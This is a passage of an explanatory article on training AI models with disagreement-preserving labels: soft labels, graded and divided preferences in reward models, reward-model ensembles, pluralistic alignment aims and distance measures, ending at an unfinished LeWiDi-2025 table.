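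The second column gives RoBERTa's losses on the full anecdotes, and the third gives its losses on a simpler task in which five people chose the less ethical of two actions.

| Training labels | Anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1.043 | 0.578 |
| Soft label | 1.027 | 0.570 |
| Individual votes | 1.045 | 0.570 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.735 | 0.495 |

On the pairs, where every item had five votes, soft labels and individual votes did equally well, as expected from the arithmetic. On the anecdotes, individual votes lost the advantage. Some anecdotes had thousands more votes than others, and the researchers suspect that the ones with the most votes dominated the training.

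Soft labels closed only about 5% of the gap between majority-label training and the best possible score on the anecdotes, and about 10% on the pairs. Most of the remaining error probably came from the models' difficulty understanding long stories. Current models read much better, so the choice of label may now matter more, but these results can't establish that.

*Scruples* also tried to separate disagreement among people from the model's uncertainty about their views. When an ordinary classifier gives "acceptable" 60%, either could be the reason. The paper therefore tested a model that predicts numbers that act like imaginary votes. Predictions of 3 and 2 and of 300 and 200 both mean 60%, but the larger numbers indicate much more certainty that the true share is near 60%. This method did about as well as soft labels, with a loss of 1.027 on the anecdotes and 0.570 on the pairs. The extra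 information could help a model that gives advice tell users whether people disagree about a question or the model is uncertain what people think.

### Tests on other tasks

More recent experiments have found larger gains, mostly on tasks other than moral judgment. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared soft and majority labels on three datasets in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, an earlier version of *Distributions In, Distributions Out*. They used existing models to turn each text or picture into numbers, then trained only a small network on those numbers, ten times for each kind of label.

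| Dataset | People per item | KL divergence from people's answers, majority → soft | Accuracy, majority → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 100 | 0.367 → 0.319 | 51.8% → 55.3% |
| Politeness | about 7 | 0.430 → 0.361 | 52.0% → 52.0% |
| Hard-to-classify pictures | about 50 | 0.596 → 0.406 | 78.5% → 78.1% |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to people's answers for the pictures, the sentences and politeness, and improved accuracy on the sentences. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but that figure matches only the reduction for the pictures. The reductions for the sentences and politeness were 13% and 16%, so the average is about 20%.

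The researchers also checked whether models were more uncertain about items that people disagreed on more. Training on soft labels raised the correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement from 0.13 to 0.28 for the sentences, from 0.23 to 0.29 for politeness and from 0.35 to 0.49 for the pictures. Even with soft labels, a model's uncertainty predicted people's disagreement only moderately well.

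Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, used data closer to moral judgment. They used 35,000 tweets and 16,000 Reddit posts labeled for the moral concerns they express, and 9,000 arguments labeled for values such as honesty. They compared RoBERTa trained on soft labels with the averaged predictions of five copies trained on majority labels. This was a demanding comparison because averaging already makes predictions less overconfident.

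Training on soft labels brought the model's uncertainty closer to people's disagreement on all three datasets. The correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.25 for arguments, from 0.29 to 0.41 for Reddit posts and from 0.51 to 0.54 for tweets. Most other calibration measures also improved, but on one the majority-label models did better for tweets and marginally better for Reddit posts. The soft-label model was slightly worse at predicting the majority label, with F1 scores 0.5 to 1.8 points lower.

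Training on individual votes failed badly with Flan-T5, a model that writes its answers as text. On Reddit posts and tweets, its uncertainty had almost no relation to people's disagreement, and its F1 scores were 15 and 22 points lower than with majority-label training. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because two losses can have the same lowest point without training reaching it. Flan-T5 also had to write a whole list of labels at once, and the researchers estimated its probabilities from 30 sampled answers. It did better on both datasets when they trained it to write how many of 30 annotators would choose each label. Developers who train text-generating models should test this before assuming that results for classifiers carry over.

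### Modelling each annotator

A classifier trained on soft labels predicts a group's answers, while one trained with annotators' identities can predict each member's. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) built a model of the second kind from the tweets that Falk and Lapesa used. Twenty-three annotators had labeled the tweets, usually three or four per tweet. For each of five moral concerns, the model predicted whether a particular annotator would say that a tweet expressed the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither.

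All versions used BERT to process the tweet. The basic version made the same prediction for everyone. Another added three numbers per annotator, which raised or lowered the score of each answer, much like the strictness term b in the model for rating scales. The most flexible version gave each annotator a separate final layer, so the same features of a tweet could affect each annotator's predicted answer differently. The average F1 score for individual answers was 62.6 for the basic version, 66.8 with the three numbers and 72.8 with separate layers.

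Some improvement was inevitable, because a model that makes one prediction for everyone must be wrong about somebody whenever annotators disagree. Much of the benefit of the three numbers also seems to come from capturing each annotator's labeling habits, since the model did about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced them with a record of how often each annotator used each label. These habits weren't just general strictness, because two annotators had similar tendencies when judging care and opposite ones when judging fairness. A single b per person would have missed that difference.

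The most flexible version was also substantially worse at predicting the group's combined label. To make that prediction, the researchers averaged the model's predictions for all 23 annotators, including people who had never labeled tweets on the topic. For those people, the model extrapolated from their responses to other material. It has no layer for anyone outside the 23, so it can't predict a new user's answer without data from that person.

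The labels describe which values a tweet expresses, and people may disagree about that for different reasons than they disagree about the father. If the approach works for verdicts, it would let a developer predict each annotator's answer to a new scenario and weight the answers to match any population. The developer could also apply the formula for doubt and disagreement to the predictions, but if the model predicts 60% for every annotator, they may all be unsure, or the model may have too little information about them.

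### When soft labels don't help

Soft labels add little when people mostly agree, since 98/2 is almost the same label as 100/0. They can also do some harm in these cases. In Falk and Lapesa's study, the model trained on soft labels for Reddit posts remained uncertain about posts on which the annotators had agreed. A developer should therefore test scenarios that divide people separately from those that don't, because an average over both can hide new uncertainty about clear wrongs.

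Soft labels make little difference when the application needs only the most common verdict. If 60% of annotators answer "acceptable" and 40% disagree, the soft label and the majority label both favour "acceptable". Accuracy barely changed on two of Singh and colleagues' three datasets. If many of the annotators' answers are careless, soft labels will teach the model to reproduce them.

Some apparent gains come from correcting old labels, so Pavlovic and colleagues also trained networks on new majority labels. In their data, the most common new answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones.

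A classifier trained on ordinary soft labels can't learn to tell group A from group B. A developer who has kept the split votes could train the classifier to predict two numbers for each scenario, the average vote and the average of p_i(1 − p_i). The targets would be 0.6 and 0.24 for group A, and 0.6 and 0 for group B.

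## Reward models trained on graded or divided preferences

Classifiers predict people's verdicts, but a chatbot that advises the father also has to write a response. Developers usually train the chatbot using a reward model, which learns from annotators' choices between two responses. The reward model gives each response a single score, which has to reflect both how strongly people prefer the response and how many of them do.

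### How comparisons become scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose one response advises the father to talk to his daughter first, and another advises him to read the messages from the person he suspects. If d is the first response's score minus the second's, the chance that an annotator prefers talking is:

P(talking preferred) = σ(d)

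The function σ is the same as in the model for rating scales. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss is −ln σ(d) for an annotator who prefers talking and −ln σ(−d) for one who prefers reading. If a share p of annotators prefer talking, the total loss is lowest at d = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose that groups A and B compare the two responses. In group B, six people strongly prefer talking and four strongly prefer reading, so the best gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. In group A, all ten people think talking is slightly better. They vote 10–0, so there is no best gap, because the loss per person keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends or the developer penalises large scores. But because the gap mixes strength of preference with agreement, a slight preference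 that everyone shares can still produce a much larger gap than strong preferences that conflict.

If the developer keeps only the majority label, group B's 6–4 vote is also treated as unanimous, so its gap has no limit either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a similar problem in reward models trained by standard methods, which favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

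### Losses for strong, slight and tied preferences

Some datasets also record how much better the preferred response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have added this information to the Bradley–Terry loss. Here d is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

- A margin demands a larger gap for a stronger preference. The loss is −ln σ(d − m), and the developers of Llama 2 tried values of m from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better".
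- Scaling gives stronger preferences more weight. The loss is −m ln σ(d), so with m = 3 for the strongest preferences and 1 for the weakest, one strong preference counts as much as three weak ones.
- A soft preference label turns strength into a probability p. The loss is the same cross-entropy as for classifiers, −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d). With p = 0.95 for the strongest preferences and 0.65 for the weakest, the best gaps are 2.94 and 0.62.

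Developers have to choose these numbers themselves, and nobody has measured whether "significantly better" really means 95%. Afsharrad and colleagues instead use ordinal regression, which estimates the boundaries between answers from the data. Suppose annotators answer on seven levels, from "reading is significantly better" through a tie to "talking is significantly better". If d is again the score for talking minus the score for reading, and τ_k is the boundary above level k, then:

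P(answer at level k or lower) = σ(τ_k − d)

This is the rating-scale model, but it uses the score gap instead of the act's severity. It has no term for the annotator, so it doesn't correct for differences in how people use the scale.

A tie falls between the two innermost boundaries. If these are −1 and 1, two responses with equal scores have a 46% chance of a tie, and two whose scores differ by 2 have a 22% chance. Developers who collect binary preferences typically discard ties or give them a neutral label, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback methods. Ordinal regression keeps the ties, but in Afsharrad and colleagues' data a tie can mean either that the responses seem about equal or that the annotator is unsure.

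The table shows the gap that minimises each loss for our two groups. Everyone in group A answers "slightly better". Everyone in group B answers "significantly better", with six preferring talking and four preferring reading. The soft labels are 0.75 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one. For ordinal regression, I fixed the boundaries at ±1, ±2 and ±3, though in practice they would come from the whole dataset.

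| Loss | Best gap for group A | Best gap for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | no limit | 0.41 |
| Margin | no limit | 2.32 |
| Scaling | no limit | 0.41 |
| Soft preference labels | 1.10 | 0.36 |
| Ordinal regression | 1.50 | 2.32 |

Margins put no upper limit on group A's gap and make group B look much less divided than it is. In group B, the six people who prefer talking outweigh the four who prefer reading, so the gap grows until it approaches 3. Ordinal regression gives group A a finite gap of 2.32, but it gives group B the same gap. At that gap, it predicts that about 0.5% of people will call reading significantly better, when 40% of group B did. Ordinal regression treats everyone's answers as the same underlying preference with some random variation, which describes two opposed camps poorly. Soft labels keep both gaps modest, but a small gap could still come from either a mild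 consensus or a bitter split.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when the boundaries are learned and every training example already falls between the right ones, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. As with group A's unanimous vote, there is no finite best answer, so they add a penalty for large boundaries.

The researchers tested the method on two datasets of helpfulness comparisons, using three language models and two benchmarks. Their best version, in which the boundaries for the two directions mirror each other, had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations, but a simpler method often did as well or better. The best version had a clearer advantage in predicting the strength of preferences. On 448 new comparisons, it predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. When the researchers added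 boundaries to reward models already trained with simpler methods, the best results were 16% and 49%.

One of the new reward models made 282 ranking errors, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. When it ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 0.5, compared with 3.8. Some of the reduction in the gap may only reflect a smaller scale, because the penalty on boundaries discourages large scores, and multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't change a reward model's rankings.

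The exact levels may matter little for deciding which response is better. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one level, the average benchmark score hardly changed. The survey of feedback methods analysed one of the same datasets and found that binary preferences contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, while scores added only a little. But a combined preference is mostly about which response is better, which binary answers record, so the result doesn't show that scores are useless for telling a slight preference from a strong one.

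*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a larger change by giving each response a probability distribution over quality levels instead of a single score. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which all the distributions have the same fixed shape. With a more flexible shape, the distribution for the advice to read the messages could have two peaks, one for people who think reading them is responsible and one for people who think it is a betrayal.

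### Several reward models in place of one

Even if a single reward model gets group B's gap exactly right, the chatbot may still give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise its score minus a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from its original behaviour. The best policy then multiplies the original odds of one response over another by e^(d/β), where d is the gap between their scores. If the chatbot was equally likely to recommend talking or reading before this training, it recommends talking 60% of the time with a gap of 0.41 and β = 1. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it recommends talking 98% of the time.

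This amplification of the majority is known as preference collapse. To avoid it, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted group of reward models, called an ensemble. For every pair of responses, the share of reward models that score one higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. Five equally weighted reward models could represent group B, with three scoring talking higher and two scoring reading higher. For group A, all five would score talking higher. The size of the gap between a reward model's two scores no longer affects the measure of agreement, so the ensemble's vote does not measure how strong the preferences are.

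Halpern and colleagues measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares. They prove that a small ensemble can keep it low, for much the same reason that an opinion poll needs only a sample of people. If k reward models each represent a randomly chosen person, the expected squared error is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

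Nobody can observe each person's complete preferences, so the researchers build the ensemble in steps. They train the first reward model on the vote shares, train the next on what the first got wrong, and recalculate the weights each time they add another. They tested this on four datasets, one of which used model scores instead of human votes. Ensembles of two to four reward models had lower error than the best possible single reward model that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

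That comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because the researchers count a reward model that always sides with the majority as giving talking 100% of the vote. Its squared error on group B is therefore 0.4² = 0.16, whereas a single Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 0.41 predicts the 60/40 split perfectly. The ensemble's main advantage is that developers can train a separate chatbot on each reward model, so that the minority's view survives the next stage of training, though they then have to train and run several chatbots.

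The ensemble's members don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people. Suppose 60% of annotators favour privacy in the father's case and 60% favour it in a case about a son's diary. Anywhere from 20% to 60% of them may have favoured it both times, and the vote shares don't narrow that range. The method doesn't need annotator codes, but if the same people judged both cases, codes would show which views they held together.

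Halpern and colleagues also show that developers can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population and still bound the resulting error. This could exclude dangerous views, but also small minorities. Under one setting their theorem allows, a reward model that matches a 10% minority on every comparison counts as an outlier, while one that matches a 40% minority doesn't. A developer should check which preferences an outlier reflects before removing it.

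### What comparisons can't reveal

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons are insufficient even when only one person's preferences matter. They distinguish ordinal feedback, which records only which response is better, from cardinal feedback, which also measures how much better it is.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two chatbots that people use only to ask the father's question and to word a birthday invitation. Chatbot X gives the father better advice, while chatbot Y writes a nicer invitation. The table shows how much two developers would value each better response.

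| Prompt | Better chatbot | Worth to a family advice service | Worth to a greeting card company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father's question | X | $50 | $1 |
| The birthday invitation | Y | $1 | $50 |

The advice service should choose X and the greeting card company should choose Y. But if we ask them only which response is better on each prompt, they give identical answers. A training method that receives only these answers must make the same choice for both, so it will be wrong for one of them. Repeating the questions doesn't help, because the answers stay the same. This is essentially Whitfill and Slocum's proof that no method using only comparisons can always find the most preferred model.

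The proof depends on a trade-off between the two prompts, because comparisons would be enough if the developer could build a chatbot that gave the better response to both. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of the 100 comparisons they tracked ended higher than it started. That fits their argument, although noise in training may also have raised the loss on some comparisons.

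Bradley–Terry can recover some information about the strength of preferences from how often people choose each option, because they choose more consistently when one is much better. The kidney studies support this for close calls, but frequency stops revealing strength once nearly everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, just as they would almost always prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The frequencies are about the same, but the improvements aren't equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

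Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 answers about responses from two existing datasets. One labeler valued the better response to a question about data structures at 6.34 more than the worse one, which was just a spreadsheet error message. A more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than its alternative. The labelers said that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than making a simple choice.

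The amounts were hypothetical, and some labelers instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. The loss is (d − w)², where d is the reward model's score gap and w is the stated value, so training pushes the gap toward that value.

In the simplest test, labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated values favoured the model that the labeler preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on binary choices. In a fuller test, training on stated values favoured the preferred response 52% of the time and binary training 51%, both hardly better than chance. Giving more weight to comparisons with higher stated values raised the figures to 57% and 53%. Binary training did better on differences of style. This pattern would be expected if the stated values directed training towards the more important improvements, but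 the figures also varied a lot with the strength of the penalty β.

### Adding up different people's strengths

Cardinal feedback doesn't solve the problem of division, because the squared loss is lowest when the gap equals the average stated value. Suppose everyone in group A would pay $2 for the advice to talk. In group B, six people would pay $10 for that advice and four would pay $10 for the advice to read. Group B's average is (6 × 10 − 4 × 10)/10 = $2, the same as group A's. As with split votes, the developer has to keep the individual answers to tell the groups apart.

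Averaging also assumes that $10 means the same to each person. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem in theory by treating the preferences as those of a single developer. But their data come from five labelers, so they divide each labeler's values by that labeler's standard deviation.

Like the correction for strict raters, this one can erase a real difference. Ana's stated values may be ten times as high as Ben's because she is richer, or because she cares more about the advice.

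Multiplying all of one person's scores by the same positive number doesn't change which responses win or the trade-offs between them for that person, but it can change the result when their scores are combined with someone else's. If Ana favours talking by 3 units and Ben favours reading by 2, talking wins. If we decide that Ben's units are worth twice as much as Ana's, reading wins by 4 to 3. Asking them more questions of the same kind wouldn't show which multiplier is right, so the developer has to make a moral choice about how much each person should count.

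Giving everyone one vote is also such a choice. It ignores how strong each preference is, but it prevents anyone from gaining influence by naming a large number. Measuring preferences in money raises further difficulties in moral cases, because an annotator may refuse to put a price on a child's safety or may not know what better advice for someone else's family is worth. A developer could use stated values to decide which prompts deserve the most attention and equal votes to decide which response is better. That would address Whitfill and Slocum's trade-off without letting the annotators with the most intense preferences outvote the others.

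### Five-point and binary data in practice

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that richer ratings change a trained model. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on binary ones. Keeping disagreement between raters reduced it about 53% more than using majority votes.

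The raters were 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each judged five responses to prompts about gender. They rated every response on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Ali and colleagues used the 5,475 toxicity ratings, which covered 1,761 responses, to train seven language models with DPO. The table shows the average change in toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

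| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.225 |
| Binary scale, all ratings kept | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average rating | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rating per response | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues made the binary data by collapsing the five-point answers into "agree" and "disagree" and dropping the neutral ones. They acknowledge in an extended version (2025) that this may not preserve the ratings' meaning. Participants were never asked a binary question, which would have made those who answered "neutral" choose a side. The 22% therefore measures the loss from simplifying five-point answers afterwards, which may differ from the loss from asking a binary question.

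The datasets also differed in size, although Ali and colleagues don't list the size of each version. The binary version had fewer ratings because it excluded neutral answers. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 labels, while averaging, majority voting and choosing one rating gave one label for each of the 1,761 responses. About 85% of responses received differing ratings, so requiring unanimity would have left around 260. The poor result for unanimous ratings may be largely due to the small amount of data.

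The scale may also have changed the number of usable comparisons. DPO trains on pairs of responses in which one is rated better than the other. If one rater disagrees that a response is toxic and another rater strongly disagrees that a different response is toxic, the five-point scale ranks the two responses but the binary scale doesn't. The DPO loss in this study didn't account for how far apart the ratings were, so the finer scale may have helped by ranking more pairs rather than by conveying how strong a preference was.

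Averaging and majority voting both gave one label per response, so the amount of data can't easily explain why averaging did so much better. But an average doesn't preserve disagreement either, so its success weakens the case that preserving disagreement made the difference. Majority voting may suit these data badly because, with about three raters per response and five possible answers, the raters can easily all choose different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. That would explain why majority voting did hardly better than keeping one rating per response.

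The raters' gender mattered almost as much as the rating scale. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the difference between the five-point and binary scales was 0.044.

GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses. Two human experts checked 50 responses, and their agreement with its scores averaged about 85%. This reasonably supports the scores, but scores from one model don't show whether people with different views would all find the responses less toxic. Less toxic responses also aren't necessarily better moral advice. A better test for moral verdicts would randomly assign annotators to binary or five-point questions, train on equal numbers of comparisons, and ask a new, varied group of people to judge the advice.

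## What a model should do when people are divided, and how to test it

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of people think the father who read his daughter's messages acted acceptably, and 40% disagree. The father then asks the model whether he did something wrong. The prediction doesn't settle what the model should tell him, because it describes what people think, and he wants advice.

### Three aims

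Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three things a model could do when people disagree:

- Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Developers can add other limits, such as safety rules.
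- Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts a perspective that someone asks for, such as a value or a school of thought, and answers faithfully from it.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

| Aim | What the model tells the father | Data the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Many people would accept what you did because she was in danger. Many others would object because you did it in secret. | Verdicts with reasons, and a rule for deciding which answers are reasonable |
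| Steerable | If you put privacy first, you should have talked to her before reading anything. | Many verdicts from each person, with an anonymous code and some record of the person's values |
| Distributional | "Acceptable" in 60% of conversations and "wrong" in the other 40% | Vote shares from a representative sample of a named population |

A stored label of 60/40 is enough only for distributional pluralism, in which the model's answers match how people's views are split. If the dataset leaves out the annotators' reasons, a model meant to present both sides has to make up the case for each. Without annotator codes, the developer can't tell which verdicts came from the same person, so the model can't learn how someone who puts privacy first would judge a new case.

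None of the three definitions covers an individual's own doubt. A distributional model that reproduces group A's 10–0 vote will output "acceptable" every time, even though none of the ten people was sure. A developer who wants the model to convey that doubt has to make that a separate aim.

The population also needs to be specified. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can match a whole population perfectly while misrepresenting every group in it. Suppose 80% of parents and 40% of other adults accept the father's act, and the two groups are the same size. A model that predicts 40% for parents and 80% for other adults still gets the overall 60% right, although it is 40 points off for both groups.

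Wu and Bodhwani also surveyed work published up to October 2026. They found 29 papers that specified both an aim and whose preferences counted. Some papers covered several combinations of the two, for a total of 38. Only four of the 38 concerned Overton pluralism, arguably the most useful aim for moral advice, and none of the four focused on a particular country or group.

Ordinary training may make all this harder. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current methods of teaching models to follow instructions make them worse at adopting perspectives and at matching populations. Models without that training did both better but followed instructions poorly. Further training on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary improved both abilities. It also seems possible to train a model to present several views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement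 Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do this with a single small model, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their views.

### The argument for preserving disagreement

All three aims assume that developers should preserve disagreement in the first place. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Some moral disagreement remains after developers remove careless answers and misunderstandings.
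2. In some of these cases, the developer can't show which side is right.
3. A model that gives only one side's verdict in such a case takes that side without good grounds, and repeats it to a great many people.
4. Developers shouldn't let a model do this when it could tell people about the disagreement.

If all four are true, developers should keep the disagreement in their data and train models to convey it.

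The first premise has good support. When annotators reviewed their own labels for pairs of sentences, for example, they stood by most of them and still disagreed with each other. The second premise doesn't require moral relativism. Someone can believe there is a correct verdict on the father and admit they can't prove it to people who disagree. The second premise does limit the argument to hard cases, since people don't need a balanced account of whether to torture a pet.

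The third premise matters more for a chatbot than for a friend. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots' confident but inconsistent advice affects users' judgments, and that unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm.

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, because a father who has to decide tonight may prefer a recommendation to a survey of opinion. But a model can recommend talking to his daughter and still mention that many parents would read the messages, so the premise rules out only advice that hides the disagreement.

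The argument doesn't depend on Xu and colleagues' stronger claim that variation is an end in itself, which is hard to accept without qualification. If disagreement were valuable in itself, we would have some reason to regret it when people came to agree that a cruel practice was wrong. It's more plausible that we should value people's freedom to reach their own conclusions, which gives developers a reason not to hide an unresolved dispute but no reason to prolong it.

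### Popularity, prejudice and random answers

A moral view can be wrong even if sixty percent of people hold it. Popularity is some evidence for a view if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, but people who grew up with the same customs don't judge independently. This objection applies more strongly to majority labels than to distributional ones, because a majority label treats the popular verdict as correct. A distributional label can just describe what people think, and a model can report it that way by saying "most people would accept this" instead of "this is acceptable". The objection still applies if the model gives its own verdict in proportion to the votes, because popularity alone then determines how often it takes each side.

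A view may also be a prejudice. Suppose some annotators accept what the father did because they think girls can't be trusted with phones, and would object if he had read his son's messages. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and they suggest restricting it to reasonable answers. A minimum share of the vote can't identify those answers, because prejudices can be common and a view held by 5% of people may be right. Somebody has to judge the reasons behind the views, and the developer should apply that judgment to the model's answers to users but keep the stored votes unchanged, so that others can check and reverse the decision.

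Developers who exclude some views as unreasonable are making moral judgments of their own, so they can't accurately promise to "represent everyone." They should publish the rule they use to decide which views to exclude.

The last objection is that random answers serve no single user. If the father asks a distributional model the same question in two separate conversations, there is a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that its answers will contradict each other. The objection is correct for personal advice, and a developer building a model for that purpose should choose one of the other two aims. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, for example to test a survey before running it, and say that random variation is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

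Sometimes a system has to make one decision for everybody. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court, which issues a binding ruling by majority vote but publishes the dissenting judges' opinions. The losing side can at least see that someone considered its reasons. But a minority that loses the same way in thousands of similar decisions may reasonably want more than a written dissent.

### Choosing one person's view at random

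A lottery would let the minority win sometimes. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study systems whose decisions affect many people, such as those that allocate kidneys. One procedure they analyse is "random dictatorship", in which the system picks one person at random for each decision and decides as that person would. On a 60/40 question, the minority gets its way 40% of the time, whereas under majority rule it never does.

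The lottery gives people no reason to lie, because a person's answer matters only if the system draws them, and in that case they will want it to be honest. With an average, someone who thinks the father deserves 60 points out of 100 could report 100 to pull the result up. The lottery also always follows a unanimous preference, since anyone the system draws would give the same answer.

Developers wouldn't need a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model whose answers vary at random can match the expected effect of separate models on everyone's welfare, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. They also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons approaches this random mix of answers, provided that annotators choose consistently, the same pool of people labels every kind of question, and the training questions resemble those the model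 gets in use. The model must also answer with the probabilities it learned. If a chatbot turns a 60/40 preference into a 98/2 policy, as in preference collapse, it gives the minority's preferred answer 2% of the time instead of 40%.

The lottery's main weakness is that it ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose a school must decide whether parents can read messages that pupils send from school accounts. Ninety-nine families would each gain 1 unit of welfare from access, but one pupil would lose 1,000 because her parents would become violent. The lottery allows access 99% of the time, so expected welfare is 0.99 × (1,000 − 99), or about 892 units, lower than if the school never allowed it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much worse the lottery can do than the best possible decision in such cases.

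They therefore also consider a system that maximises total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a minimum level. This amounts to giving extra weight to people who otherwise would. They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Without a minimum, the lottery, ordinary training and simply maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Adding a minimum prevented the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of that reduction. The lottery's worst case did not arise in these data, or in data on kidneys, food donations and self-driving cars.

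The lottery requires knowing only which option each person prefers, but a minimum also requires the developer to know how strong those preferences are, in units that mean the same for everyone. Ana's and Ben's stated values were hard to add up because they weren't in such units.

The results also assume that each person adds up fixed weights for the features of a case. This assumption fails for someone to whom secrecy matters only when the daughter is over 12, unless the developer adds that combination as a feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues also accept that lying isn't a serious problem for chatbots yet, so the lottery is more relevant to systems that allocate scarce goods.

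### Measuring the distance from people's answers

Whatever the aim, a developer needs to measure how far a model's answers are from people's. Suppose people rate how wrong an act is from 1 to 5, and everyone answers 4. A model that always answers 5 is closer to them than one that always answers 1, but not every measure reflects that.

The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the two sets of shares, answer by answer. Both models give 0% to the answer that 100% of people chose and 100% to an answer that nobody chose, so both score 1 + 1 = 2.

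The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the answers are. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand, and multiply the amount of sand that has to move by the number of points it moves. Turning the first model's answers into people's answers means moving everything by one point, so the distance is 1. For the second model it is 3. On a scale with equal steps, there is a simple formula:

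W = Σ_k |F(k) − G(k)|

F(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model. For the model that always answers 1, the two shares differ by 1 at k = 1, 2 and 3 and are equal after that, so the differences add up to 3.

| People's answers | Model's answers | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | All 5 | 2 | 1 |
| All 4 | All 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Half 1, half 5 | All 3 | 2 | 2 |
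| Half 1, half 5 | All 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last two rows show a weakness of the Wasserstein distance. When people split evenly between the two ends, any model that always gives the same answer scores 2, whether it picks one end or a middle answer that nobody gave. The Manhattan distance distinguishes these models, so both are worth reporting. The Wasserstein formula also treats every step on the scale as the same size, an assumption that the ordinal model for rating scales avoids.

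With only two possible answers, their order makes no difference. If people split 60/40 and the model splits 90/10, the Manhattan distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Researchers used both distances in LeWiDi-2025 (Learning With Disagreements), a competition in predicting disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tasks: predicting the share of annotators who gave each answer, and predicting what each annotator had answered. Fifteen teams took part. None of the four datasets was about morality, so the results apply to moral verdicts only by analogy.

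The table compares Opt-ICL, the overall winner, with a baseline that always predicts the most common answer or distribution. Lower scores are better.

| What annotators judged | Possible answers | Shares: baseline → winner | Individuals: baseline → winner |
|---|---|---|---|
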